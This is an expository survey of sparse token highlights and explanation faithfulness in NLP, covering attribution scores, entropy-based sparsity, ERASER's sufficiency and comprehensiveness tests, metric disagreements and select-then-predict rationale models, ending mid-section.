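# Sparse Token Highlights and Faithful Explanation in Natural Language Processing

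## What a sparse highlight is and what would make it faithful

Natural language processing (NLP) is the field that builds computer systems for reading and writing text. Most current systems are neural networks, which are too large and complex for anyone to see directly why they produced a given output. A common way to explain an output is to mark a few words of the input as the ones that mattered. For example, if a system called a film review positive, the explanation might be the word "nice" marked in yellow.

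A highlight is an explanation made up of words selected from the input, and it is sparse if it has few words. Sparse highlights are quick to read. A one-word highlight sometimes shows what the system really used, but not always. How strongly its shortness suggests that it does depends on what made it short.

### Tokens, scores and highlights

Language models handle text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The review "The movie was good, it was actually nice" has eight tokens if each word counts as one and punctuation is ignored. *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations* (Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2020) applies a made-up four-rule sentiment model to this review. The model returns 0.9 if the text contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good", and otherwise 0. For this review, it returns 0.7. Because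 the model is so simple, anyone can see its reasoning and check an explanation against it.

An attribution score measures how much one token contributed to the output. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, lists several families of methods for computing it. Some delete or mask a token and record how the output changes. Others use gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to tiny changes in the token's numerical representation. Shapley values, which come from game theory, average a word's effect over every possible selection of the other words. For the toy model and the eight-word review, they are 0.4 for "nice", 0.3 for "good" and zero for the rest.

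A highlight keeps a set of words and drops their scores. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes the top-k rule as the usual way to turn scores into a highlight. The rule keeps the k tokens with the highest scores. With k at 1 the highlight is "nice", and with k at 2 it is "nice" and "good".

In a free-text rationale, by contrast, the model writes its explanation in its own sentences, such as "The reviewer enjoyed the film", which may contain words and facts that are not in the input. The best-known kind is a chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer.

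### Two ways to measure sparsity

For a highlight, the natural measure is the share of tokens selected. One word out of eight is 12.5%, and two are 25%.

Attribution scores need something else, because a method may give every token a little credit. One option is a cut-off. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) counts the share of tokens whose score is at least 0.1 in absolute value, which is simple but depends on the scale of the scores. Entropy avoids the cut-off. Take the absolute value of each score and divide by the total, so that the scores become shares p₁ to pₙ that add up to 1. The entropy is then

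H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + pₙ ln pₙ).

Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, use this quantity unchanged and call it complexity. Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, divide it by its largest possible value, ln n, so it ranges from 0 (one token has all the credit) to 1 (all tokens have equal credit).

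Four tokens with scores 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 have an entropy of about 0.94. The maximum for four tokens is ln 4, about 1.39, so the normalised entropy is about 0.68. Four equal scores give exactly 1. The 0.68 may seem high when one token holds 70% of the credit, so a paper can report "high" entropy even when one token dominates. The Shapley scores for the film review, with credit on only two of eight words, have a normalised entropy of about 0.33.

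### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the standard definitions. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the difference with an imaginary system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would do well with it because sensible-looking highlights would go with correct answers, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model decided. For the same reason, Jacovi and Goldberg keep human judgement out of faithfulness tests. People who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would also already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

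They also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation is an approximation and loses information, so every method will be unfaithful on some inputs, and a yes-or-no standard would reject them all. They would rather grade a method by model and task (it might do well enough on film reviews and badly on question answering) or by region of the input space, down to single inputs. On this view, one unfaithful sparse highlight proves very little, and it is more important to find out whether sparser highlights tend to be more faithful, and for which models, tasks and inputs.

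Turning the definition into a number is harder. Jacovi and Goldberg treat a heatmap of scores as a claim about which words matter more than others, which can be tested. The usual tests are erasure tests, chiefly sufficiency (how far the model's confidence drops when only the highlight stays) and comprehensiveness (how far it drops when the highlight is removed). Shanklin and colleagues prove that these two can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Jacovi and Goldberg, who wrote the definition down, are also among its critics. Their 2020 paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, calls the requirement "vague and incomplete" because a highlight can be the only text a model's final stage received and still mislead a reader about how that text affected the output. This can happen through label encoding, in which the choice of highlighted words gives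 away the answer.

### The case for trusting short highlights

If a sentiment model bases its decision on two or three strong words, the full and true explanation of that decision is two or three words long, and a thirty-word highlight must be mostly filler. Some text classifiers plausibly work this way, and for them a short highlight is at least the right length. Du, Liu and colleagues (2019) write in *Learning Credible Deep Neural Networks with Rationale Regularization*, "Simpler explanations are more credible". They reason that when a prediction depends a little on everything, nobody can identify the pattern that triggered it.

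A second argument concerns checking, and it seems to me the better of the two only if someone does the checking.

*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) points out that the whole input is always a sufficient explanation, since a model given the whole input returns its original answer. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) adds that larger sets of inputs are generally more likely to be sufficient. A sufficiency test is therefore harder for a two-word highlight to pass than for a long one, and passing it is stronger evidence. Without the test, a highlight's shortness is no evidence that it is sufficient.

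Readability is a good reason to want short highlights, though it has no bearing on what the model did. Bhatt and colleagues note that people cannot process much information at once, and that an explanation using every feature may be faithful but too hard to understand. However, *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) acknowledges that, without large user studies, it is difficult to say whether sparse or dense heatmaps are easier to interpret in practice.

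### Where the inference breaks

If a model relies on few words, a faithful highlight will be sparse, but sparsity alone does not show that a highlight is faithful. A 100-word review has 161,700 possible three-word highlights, all equally sparse, and nearly all of them misidentify the words that any particular model relies on.

Entropy has the same limitation, because randomly shuffling the attribution scores among the words doesn't change it. Bhatt and colleagues give a small example, for another purpose, with two explanations of a two-feature input. One gives all the credit to the first feature and the other gives it all to the second. Both have a complexity of zero, the lowest possible, even though they credit entirely different features.

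Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, scored explanations from two language models on two tasks, fact-checking and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Explanations made of single tokens and those made of paired phrases had about the same entropy, a measure of how concentrated an explanation is, but their results differed on erasure tests with equal numbers of tokens. Single tokens were the most comprehensive type in 7 of 12 comparisons and paired phrases in none. Paired phrases were the most sufficient type in 7 of 12 and single tokens in 3. The match in entropy is only rough, because a phrase pair is a different unit from a token.

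A model can defeat a short highlight in at least three ways.

A text can contain redundant evidence for a prediction, and a short highlight may show only one piece of it. In *What made you do this?*, Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018) found a beer review with three non-overlapping sets of words, each enough by itself for a neural network to predict a positive aroma rating. A highlight of just the first set would be sufficient, but a reader who took it for the whole explanation would wrongly expect the prediction to change if those words were removed.

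Redundancy can also distort the scores. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score that credits each passage in a prompt only with the information that the rest of the prompt lacks. Under ideal conditions, two exact copies of a passage both score zero. Zero is a sensible measure of what each copy adds, but a reader could easily conclude that the model ignored the content.

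Highlighting the highest-scoring words can miss words that matter only in combination. In "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good", the toy model returns 0.9 because "very" and "good" appear together. "Very" alone adds nothing. The Shapley scores are 0.417 for "good", 0.367 for "nice" and 0.116 for "very", so a top-2 highlight keeps "good" and "nice". On those two words the model returns 0.7. The two-word highlight that reproduces the 0.9 is "very good".

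The problem is that heatmaps and their tests assume that different parts of the input contribute independently, an assumption Jacovi and Goldberg identify but do not endorse. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a related limit for models that build a prediction from one contribution per feature. For certain polynomial functions of correlated features, the contributions cannot match the true effects of adding groups of features, and the computed minimum error grows exponentially with the number of features. Longer lists of single-feature scores have the same limit, so it is not a reason to prefer dense explanations.

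A sparse highlight can mislead when influence is spread thinly over many words. A long review may contain forty mild compliments, none of which would change the verdict if removed. Highlighting any five of them looks tidy but leaves out the influence of the rest. Meister and colleagues found high normalised entropy in the measured influence of input words across three text-classification tasks, so this case is not unusual.

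A short highlight can even be perfectly sufficient and still leave out most of what the model did. Camburu and colleagues describe a second toy model that adds up scores for the different aspects of a beer. Given a review with an amazing appearance (1), a good smell (0.6) and a bad taste (−0.6), it returns 1. The words "amazing" and "appearance" alone give the same result, so they form the smallest sufficient highlight. But the model also counted smell and taste, whose scores cancelled out.

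### Imposed and measured sparsity

A highlight can be short because the model used few words, or because a person or a training procedure made it short. The top-k rule is the simplest example of the second case. With k set to 3, every review gets three highlighted words, whether the model used one word or fifty. Someone fixed that length beforehand, so it carries no information about the model.

A penalty is a softer way to limit length. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* trains a network to output a prediction and a set of inputs that should suffice for it, with separate penalties for unfaithfulness and size. The size penalty is needed in this design because training for accuracy and faithfulness alone may often produce larger sets.

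For training texts without human-marked words, Du and colleagues add a penalty to the training loss equal to the sum of the absolute values of the attribution scores. These scores measure how the model's output changes when words are removed, so the penalty alters the model as well as the explanation. The model might come to rely on fewer words, in which case the sparse explanation would be true. It might also come to rely on redundant evidence, so that removing any one word changes the output little. Either change would lower the penalty, and the sparsity of the scores is not enough to determine which occurred.

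Measured sparsity starts from a trained model and does not fix the highlight's length in advance. Carter and colleagues' procedure masks the word whose loss lowers the model's output least, then repeats this until every word is masked. It then restores the words in reverse order and stops as soon as the output is back above a chosen threshold. If one review needs three words and another needs thirty, the difference reflects something about how the model handles the two reviews. The procedure also sets the first group of words aside and searches the rest for another group, which is how it found the three separate grounds in the beer review.

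The measured highlight depends on the chosen threshold and on what replaces a masked word. The search is also greedy, so although removing any single word from the final set would drop the output below the threshold, a smaller set may exist elsewhere in the text. Attribution scores vary even more. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. It concludes that scores are meaningful only relative to the assumptions of the method that produced them. This also applies to a measured concentration of scores on a few tokens, which is stronger evidence when a second method with different assumptions picks out the same tokens.

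## The ERASER benchmark: sufficiency and comprehensiveness

The usual erasure tests come from *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark that gives researchers shared data and scoring rules for comparing methods. The two scores it introduced, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, are still in regular use. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), which studies language models after the removal of some attention layers, and *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) report both scores.

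### Seven datasets with human highlights

ERASER combines seven existing datasets. Each text comes with a correct answer and the evidence people highlighted for it.

| Dataset | Task | Average tokens per text | Share people highlighted (training texts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | Say whether a clinical trial found that a treatment raised, lowered or did not change an outcome | 4,761 | 1.3% |
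| BoolQ | Answer a yes/no question about a Wikipedia article | 3,583 | 6.6% |
| Movie Reviews | Call a review positive or negative | 774 | 9.4% |
| FEVER | Say whether a source supports or refutes a claim | 327 | 20.0% |
| MultiRC | Judge a proposed answer to a reading question | 303 | 17.4% |
| CoS-E | Answer a multiple-choice common-sense question | 28 | 26.6% |
| e-SNLI | Say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither | 16 | 27.3% |

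How much text people highlight depends heavily on their instructions. The original annotators of the film reviews did not have to mark all the evidence, and they highlighted 7.5% of the text in the validation set. DeYoung and colleagues then hired people to mark everything relevant, and in 50 validation reviews the share was 19.1%. For the clinical trials, the share rose from 1.4% to 4.5%.

Overlap with these human highlights measures plausibility. To measure faithfulness, ERASER uses erasure tests, which need only the model and the highlight.

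### The two formulas

Let m(x) be the probability that a model gives to its predicted answer after reading the whole text x. Let r be the highlight on its own, and x∖r the text with the highlight deleted. Then

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x∖r).

All three terms are probabilities of the label the model predicted from the full text. If the model classified the full review as positive, each term is the probability of "positive", even if the model would classify the shortened text as negative.

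A low sufficiency score is good because it means the model is about as confident with the highlight alone as with the whole text. A high comprehensiveness score is good because it means the model is less confident without the highlight. Either score can be negative, which means the model was more confident with some of the text removed.

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can diverge. In an invented example, a model gives a film review containing the words "great" and "superb" a 0.92 probability of being positive.

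| Highlight | Probability with only the highlight | Probability without the highlight | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "great" | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| "great", "superb" | 0.91 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.62 |

The one-word highlight does well on sufficiency because "great" is almost enough by itself to produce the prediction. But it fails on comprehensiveness, because deleting "great" barely changes the prediction while "superb" is still there. The two-word highlight passes both tests.

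Neither formula accounts for the length of the highlight. A highlight that covers the entire review is trivially sufficient, and its comprehensiveness is the difference between the model's predicted probability for the full text and for an empty one. A poor comprehensiveness score for a short highlight may therefore mean that it has the wrong words, or only that it has too few. A fair comparison of two methods needs highlights of equal length.

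### From attribution scores to highlights of several lengths

The tester has to choose k for the top-k rule. DeYoung and colleagues suggest either keeping as many top-scoring tokens as people highlighted on average in that dataset, or trying several values of k and averaging the results.

For the second way, the tester ranks the tokens by score and forms five highlights from the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%. In a 100-token review these have 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 tokens. The tester deletes each highlight from the full review in turn and records the drop in confidence. Averaged comprehensiveness is

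(1/6) × Σ [m(x) − m(x∖rₖ)], with k running from 0 to 5,

where r₀ is an empty highlight and r₁ to r₅ are the five real ones. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that the five drops are 0.02, 0.10, 0.25, 0.45 and 0.60. The empty highlight adds a drop of 0, the total is 1.42, and the average is about 0.24. Some later papers leave out the empty highlight and divide by five, which gives 0.28 for the same model and explanation. The procedure for sufficiency is the same, except that the tester keeps each highlight and deletes the rest. Papers call these averages the "area over the perturbation curve", or AOPC.

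Averaging avoids an arbitrary choice of length, but readers can't tell from the average whether one token was enough or the model needed half the review. The top-ranked token is in all five highlights, while a token ranked 40th out of 100 is only in the longest.

### The first results

DeYoung and colleagues compared scores from attention weights, gradients and LIME with random scores. Attention weights are numbers inside a network that set how much each token contributes when the network combines tokens. LIME alters the text many times, records the model's answers and fits a simple model to them. For the five datasets below, the tested model was built on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Each cell gives averaged comprehensiveness, then averaged sufficiency.

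| Dataset | Attention | Gradients | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie Reviews | 0.129 / 0.097 | 0.142 / 0.112 | 0.187 / 0.093 | 0.058 / 0.330 |
| FEVER | 0.037 / 0.122 | 0.059 / 0.136 | 0.212 / 0.014 | 0.034 / 0.122 |
| MultiRC | 0.036 / 0.052 | 0.077 / 0.064 | 0.213 / −0.079 | 0.029 / 0.081 |
| CoS-E | 0.080 / 0.217 | 0.124 / 0.226 | 0.223 / 0.143 | 0.072 / 0.224 |
| e-SNLI | 0.105 / 0.583 | 0.180 / 0.472 | 0.437 / 0.389 | 0.081 / 0.487 |

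LIME had the best score on both tests in six of the seven datasets. It has an advantage here because it builds its scores by altering the text and watching the output, which is close to what the tests do. Attention agreed best with the human highlights in five of the seven, yet on FEVER it did hardly better than random scores on either test. The models are long out of date, but the results are an early example, on a common benchmark, of the most plausible explanations not being the most faithful.

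The table also shows that a raw score means little on its own. A sufficiency of 0.389 is the best result on e-SNLI, while random tokens score 0.330 on the film reviews.

DeYoung and colleagues did not score select-then-predict models, in which one part picks a highlight and a second part predicts from that highlight alone, for sufficiency or comprehensiveness. They considered such models faithful by construction. They also described how to measure faithfulness as an open question and did not claim that their two scores were the best possible.

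### When human highlights fail the tests

If people mark the right evidence and a model has learned the task, human highlights should score well. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) tested this in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, using six datasets and four kinds of model. Their strongest model was RoBERTa, a refinement of BERT. They reverse the sign of sufficiency and count negative drops as zero. The figures here are drops, so lower is better.

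Some failures come from the highlight. In one abusive comment to a Wikipedia editor, the annotator marked one insult and missed another. The highlight had a perfect sufficiency of 0 but a comprehensiveness of only 0.001, the same pattern as in the "great" and "superb" example. In a FEVER example, the annotator left out the title of the album that the claim was about, and sufficiency was a very poor 0.995.

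Other failures come from the model. One e-SNLI pair says that a man "sits" on a couch and that he is "laying down" on it. The annotator sensibly marked "sits" and "laying" as the contradiction. Comprehensiveness was 0.999, so the prediction depended on those words, but sufficiency was 0.998, so the two words alone could not support it. Deleting most of a text creates an out-of-distribution input, which can distort scores like this one.

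Their last example matters most for sparsity. The comment contained no personal attack, so the annotator highlighted nothing. This is the sparsest highlight possible, and it had an almost perfect sufficiency of 0.029 because the model predicts "no attack" even when given an empty text.

RoBERTa's average comprehensiveness scores for human highlights were between about 0.3 and 0.5. In five of the six datasets, the same highlights were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for much simpler and less accurate models. Changes in confidence also did not consistently match changes in accuracy. When RoBERTa read only the highlights on MultiRC, its confidence fell by 0.15 but its accuracy rose. On a dataset of short film-review snippets, its confidence fell by almost the same amount and its accuracy also fell.

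### Putting the scores on a common scale

To correct for a model's default answer, Carton and colleagues measure how far confidence falls when the model reads nothing at all. They call this the null difference:

N = m(x) − m(empty text).

When lower sufficiency counts as better, their normalisation amounts to dividing both scores by N and limiting the results to between 0 and 1. In the invented review, suppose the model gives an empty text a 0.20 probability of being positive, so N is 0.72. The one-word highlight then has a normalised sufficiency of about 0.06 and comprehensiveness of 0.03, while the two-word highlight has 0.01 and 0.86. Normalisation changes the scores little here because this model has no strong default.

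For the harmless comment, however, normalisation turns an almost perfect score into the worst possible one. Its highlight is empty, so the drop is N itself and the normalised sufficiency is N divided by N, or 1. Normalisation also showed that, across the whole dataset, highlights for "no attack" were barely more informative than an empty text.

Carton and colleagues also test whether a highlight contains irrelevant or redundant words by deleting a growing share of its tokens at random and measuring how quickly both scores worsen. If sufficiency worsens slowly, the highlight contains words of one kind or the other. Comprehensiveness distinguishes the two. It falls quickly when the words are redundant, because a word removed from the highlight stays in the rest of the text and still supports the prediction. The invented review shows this pattern. Dropping "superb" from the two-word highlight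 worsens sufficiency only from 0.01 to 0.04, but comprehensiveness falls from 0.62 to 0.02. Human highlights for the film reviews, the snippets and the abusive comments showed the same redundancy, while the highlighted words in e-SNLI and MultiRC mostly depended on one another.

*Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) shows that the averaged scores depend on how many inputs a model uses, as well as on its default answer. The paper compares two models that add up four inputs. The first has weights 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and the second has weights 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. When all four inputs equal 1, the weights are the exact explanation. Deleting inputs one at a time, starting with the most important, lowers the first model's output by 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, for an average (comprehensiveness) of 0.75. The second model's output drops by 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, for an average of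 0.90. Sufficiency is 0.50 for the first model and 0.35 for the second. The second model scores better on both tests because it relies mostly on one input, even though both explanations are perfectly faithful.

This is a serious problem for testing whether sparsity makes explanations more faithful. If a training method makes a model rely on fewer words, average comprehensiveness can rise even when the explanations are no more accurate than before. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading conferences that compared such averages across models. They propose searching for the best and worst possible token orderings for each model and text, then reporting where the explanation's score falls between them. Both toy explanations then get a perfect score. An exact search must try every ordering, so they use an approximation for longer texts.

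### Real explanations against random ones

A useful metric should at least score a real explanation better than random numbers. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, measure how often this happens and call the result diagnosticity. They created 8,000 pairs for each combination of three datasets and two models, BERT and an older type of network called a CNN. Each pair matched an explanation from a standard method, such as LIME or gradients, with random scores for the same text.

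| Metric | BERT | CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% |
| Does deleting the top token change the answer? | 8.1% | 10.5% |

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency ranked first and second among six metrics for both models. The last row is far below chance mainly because of ties. Deleting one word rarely changes the answer, so the real and the random explanation usually both fail. A test based on a single token and a yes-or-no outcome can hardly distinguish between explanations.

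Chan and colleagues cut real and random scores at the same five lengths, so the results reflect which words were chosen rather than how many. The results are still modest, since random scores did at least as well as a real method in about a quarter of the pairs. The study also has to assume that the real methods are usually more faithful than chance, which is plausible but is part of what such metrics are meant to establish. The figures also depend on the set-up. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) reports only 39.4% for normalised comprehensiveness and 34.9% for normalised sufficiency. The position is no better for free-text rationales. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) edited models so that two versions gave the same answer for different reasons, and all the metrics they tested often failed to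 beat a random baseline.

Metrics that are good on average can still disagree about a single case. Chan and colleagues scored four explanations of a CNN's prediction on the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". LIME's explanation ranked last on sufficiency but first on a metric that counts how many top tokens must be removed before the prediction changes.

### Opposite rankings for the same explanations

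The reversal that Shanklin and colleagues prove for sufficiency and comprehensiveness can also occur between either of them and a third metric, infidelity. Infidelity is the average squared error when attribution scores are used to predict how much deleting words lowers the model's output, so lower is better. For example, if a word has a score of 0.15, deleting it should lower the output by 0.15.

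Their counterexample has four inputs, which can stand for the words A, B, C and D. The outputs below are the model's scores divided by 20 to turn them into probabilities.

| Words the model reads | Probability |
|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 1.00 |
| B, C, D | 0.40 |
| A, C, D | 0.85 |
| A, B, D | 0.90 |
| A, B, C | 0.95 |
| A, B | 0.05 |
| B, C | 0.35 |
| C, D | 0.30 |
| A, D | 0.25 |

The probability is 0 with one word or none. We compare three explanations, each of which also yields a highlight of its two top-scoring words.

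| Scores for A, B, C, D | Highlight | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | A, B | 0 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 0.10, 0.20, 0.15, 0.05 | B, C | 0.064 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 0.10, 0.05, 0.20, 0.15 | C, D | 0.070 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

The scores in the first row equal the effect of deleting each word, so infidelity is 0. But the words work in combination, and A and B alone give only 0.05, so the highlight "A, B" is the worst of the three on both erasure tests. "B, C" does better than "C, D" on sufficiency because its words alone give 0.35 rather than 0.30. It does worse on comprehensiveness because deleting B and C leaves A and D, which give 0.25, while deleting C and D leaves A and B, which give 0.05. All three highlights have two of the four words, so they are equally sparse. The example is artificial,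 and none of its highlights is close to sufficient. It proves that reversals are possible but doesn't show how common they are.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that each metric correctly tests a different claim, so they reject the conclusion that at least two of the metrics must be poor measures of faithfulness. A highlight may mean "the prediction depends on these words", which comprehensiveness tests, or "these words are enough for the prediction", which sufficiency tests. Attribution scores may mean "deleting this word will change the output by this much", which infidelity tests. All these claims are about the model's behaviour, and requiring an explanation to be accurate does not determine which of them it makes. In the invented review, "great" is a fair answer to what would have been enough for the prediction, but a bad answer to what the model needed.

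The choice therefore depends on what people will do with the explanation. Shanklin and colleagues discuss the notices that US lenders must send when they refuse credit. These notices state the principal reasons for the refusal, so they work like sparse highlights of the application. Suppose that a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but only when both are present. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 equally, assigning 2 to each factor, so a two-reason notice names late payments and inquiries. But correcting either of the omitted factors would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the reasons on the notice. An applicant whose credit use was misreported would have no reason to check it. Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone doesn't always solve the problem.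 If two faults are present and either is enough to trigger a penalty, fixing only one changes nothing, so this method assigns no importance to either.

### What sufficiency says about a highlight's value

A good sufficiency score is easy to over-interpret as a sign that the highlighted words are useful to a model. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) tested this interpretation with human highlights, six datasets and four small language models. If sufficient highlights contain strong clues, a model should easily learn which tokens belong to them, and training a classifier to attend to those tokens should improve its answers.

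The results supported neither expectation. Sufficiency did not correlate with how well models learned to pick out the highlighted tokens. Only BERT showed a moderate correlation in the expected direction with the benefit of guided training (−0.49), and with six data points it was not statistically significant.

When individual texts were compared, models were often more accurate on those with the worst sufficiency scores, where confidence fell most without the surrounding words. For BERT with guided training, on arguments about unfamiliar topics, accuracy was 62 percentage points higher in the worst-scoring tenth of texts than in the best-scoring tenth. For another model, ModernBERT, there was almost no gap. Part of the effect is arithmetic, because Kamp and colleagues track the probability of the correct answer, not of the predicted one. With two possible answers, that probability can fall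 by more than 0.5 only if it started above 0.5, which means the model was initially right.

Kamp and colleagues conclude that sufficiency measures what the text outside the highlight contributes, and they rename it "contextual impact". In one film review, the model gave the correct answer a higher probability when it saw only the highlighted words "the greatest family-oriented" than when it saw the full sentence, so the other words lowered that probability. A score near zero means only that the remaining words make little net difference. They may be irrelevant or redundant, or their effects may cancel out.

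In one comparison, Kamp and colleagues varied highlight length directly. For each text in a hate-speech dataset, they built one highlight from the words that every annotator chose and another from the words that at least one annotator chose. The shorter consensus highlights had worse sufficiency in all four models and were also less useful for training in most cases.

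## Models that predict from a few selected words

Erasure tests examine a model that has read the whole text. In a select-then-predict model, one part selects the highlight and another makes the prediction from the highlight alone. DeYoung and colleagues therefore considered such models faithful by construction. This is the best argument for trusting a sparse highlight, but it applies only to the part that makes the prediction, not to the part that selects the highlight.

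### The original design

In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) proposed the design that most later work builds on. They require a highlight to be "short and sufficient", meaning it has few words and leads to nearly the same prediction as the full text. The model learns to pick these words using only texts and their correct answers, without example highlights.

Lei and colleagues' model has two parts, a selector and a predictor, which they call the generator and the encoder. The selector reads the whole text and gives each word a probability of selection. Random draws from these probabilities produce a binary mask, a list with a 1 for each word to keep and a 0 for each word to drop. In the simpler version the draws are independent, while in the other each draw depends on the words already selected. The predictor then reads only the kept words.

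For a single rating, the loss for one text and one mask is

(prediction from kept words − correct rating)² + λ₁ × (number of kept words) + λ₂ × (number of switches between kept and dropped words).

The researchers choose the weights λ₁, which penalises length, and λ₂, which penalises scattered selection. Lei and colleagues set λ₂ to twice λ₁ when they evaluated the highlights. With these weights, keeping "actually nice" in "The movie was good, it was actually nice" adds a penalty of 4λ₁: 2λ₁ for the two words and 2λ₁ for the one switch. Keeping "good" and "nice" takes three switches, which raises the penalty to 8λ₁. The scattered pair is only worth selecting if it improves the prediction by more than the extra 4λ₁.

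A mask either keeps a word or drops it, so training can't move a word gradually into the highlight. Instead, it samples several masks for each text, computes the loss for each one, and makes the masks with low losses more likely.

The first term compares the prediction with the correct rating, not with a prediction from the full text, which the predictor never reads during this training. "Sufficient" here therefore means enough to get the right answer. The sufficiency score in ERASER instead measures whether a model's answer stays the same, right or wrong.

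Lei and colleagues tested the model on beer reviews with an average length of 145 words and separate ratings for appearance, smell and palate (how the beer feels in the mouth). People had marked which sentences in about 1,000 reviews discussed each aspect. The table shows the share of selected words that fell in the sentences marked for the aspect being predicted. All methods selected 13–14% of the text for appearance and 7% for each of the other two, or about 20 and 10 words in an average review.

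| Method | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple classifier using single words and word pairs | 38.3% | 21.6% | 24.9% |
| Attention weights | 80.6% | 88.4% | 65.3% |
| Selector, independent draws | 94.8% | 93.8% | 79.3% |
| Selector, dependent draws | 96.3% | 95.1% | 80.2% |

The predictions were also nearly as good as the best full-text model's when the selector kept few words. These results are strong, but agreement with human markings is evidence that the highlights are plausible, not that they are faithful. Lei and colleagues tuned λ₁ to avoid highlights that were too long or too short, so the lengths are not a finding about the model.

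The model's task in the other experiment was to find similar questions on AskUbuntu, a technical help forum. Using 11.6% of the words, it scored 54.6 out of 100 on a measure of ranking quality. It scored 53.0 using the full body of the question and 60.0 using the title alone. Cutting most of a rambling question did not hurt the ranking here and may have improved it. Some highlights contained error messages, which help match questions but are usually absent from titles.

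### What the guarantee covers

Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) make the argument for faithfulness most directly in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*. In a network such as BERT, the internal representation of each word can contain information from every other word, so a high score for "nice" may reflect other words in the review. Dropping words before the predictor reads the text avoids this problem, however complex the predictor is, because the highlight is "the only text available to the predictor".

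If the predictor received only 10 words of a 145-word review, the other 135 played no part in its computation, and no erasure test is needed to show this. This guarantee is an advantage over a heatmap. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025) call it "certification of exclusion" in *Breaking Free from MMI*, and *Learn from A Rationalist* (2026) still presents it as a feature of the design.

The guarantee that the predictor uses only the selected words holds however many words are selected. If the selector kept every word, the guarantee would still hold, but it would rule out none of the input. A shorter highlight rules out more, which makes the guarantee more informative but no more secure.

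The predictor may not use every word it receives, and could ignore nine words out of ten. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that they do not clearly understand how the predictor uses a highlight, and that their approach cannot readily explain why the selector chose those words.

The second gap is more serious because the selector reads the whole text, so words outside the highlight can affect the final answer by changing which words the selector passes on. In the extreme case, called label encoding, the choice of words itself encodes the answer. The model as a whole is therefore not "faithful by construction", although its predictor is.

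The guarantee is also narrower in question answering. The models of Jain and colleagues select words only from the passage, while the predictor can read the full question. The highlight therefore shows which parts of the passage the predictor read, but the question may also have influenced the prediction.

### Training the two parts separately

Lei and colleagues' design is hard to train. The selector needs a competent predictor to learn which words are useful, but the predictor can only learn from the words the selector gives it. *Learn from A Rationalist* calls this a "chicken and egg" dilemma. Jain and colleagues trained the model five times on short film-review sentences, changing only the random starting point. Its F1 score, which measures classification quality from 0 to 1 and counts both false alarms and missed cases, ranged from 0.47 to 0.84. The selector also tended to keep either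 everything or nothing, so Jain and colleagues had to impose a fixed length when testing it.

An alternative, FRESH, has three steps. First, an ordinary classifier learns the task from full texts, and an attribution method scores how much each word influences its predictions. Second, a rule such as top-k uses the scores to select highlights. Third, a new classifier learns the task from the highlights alone and makes all the predictions that users see.

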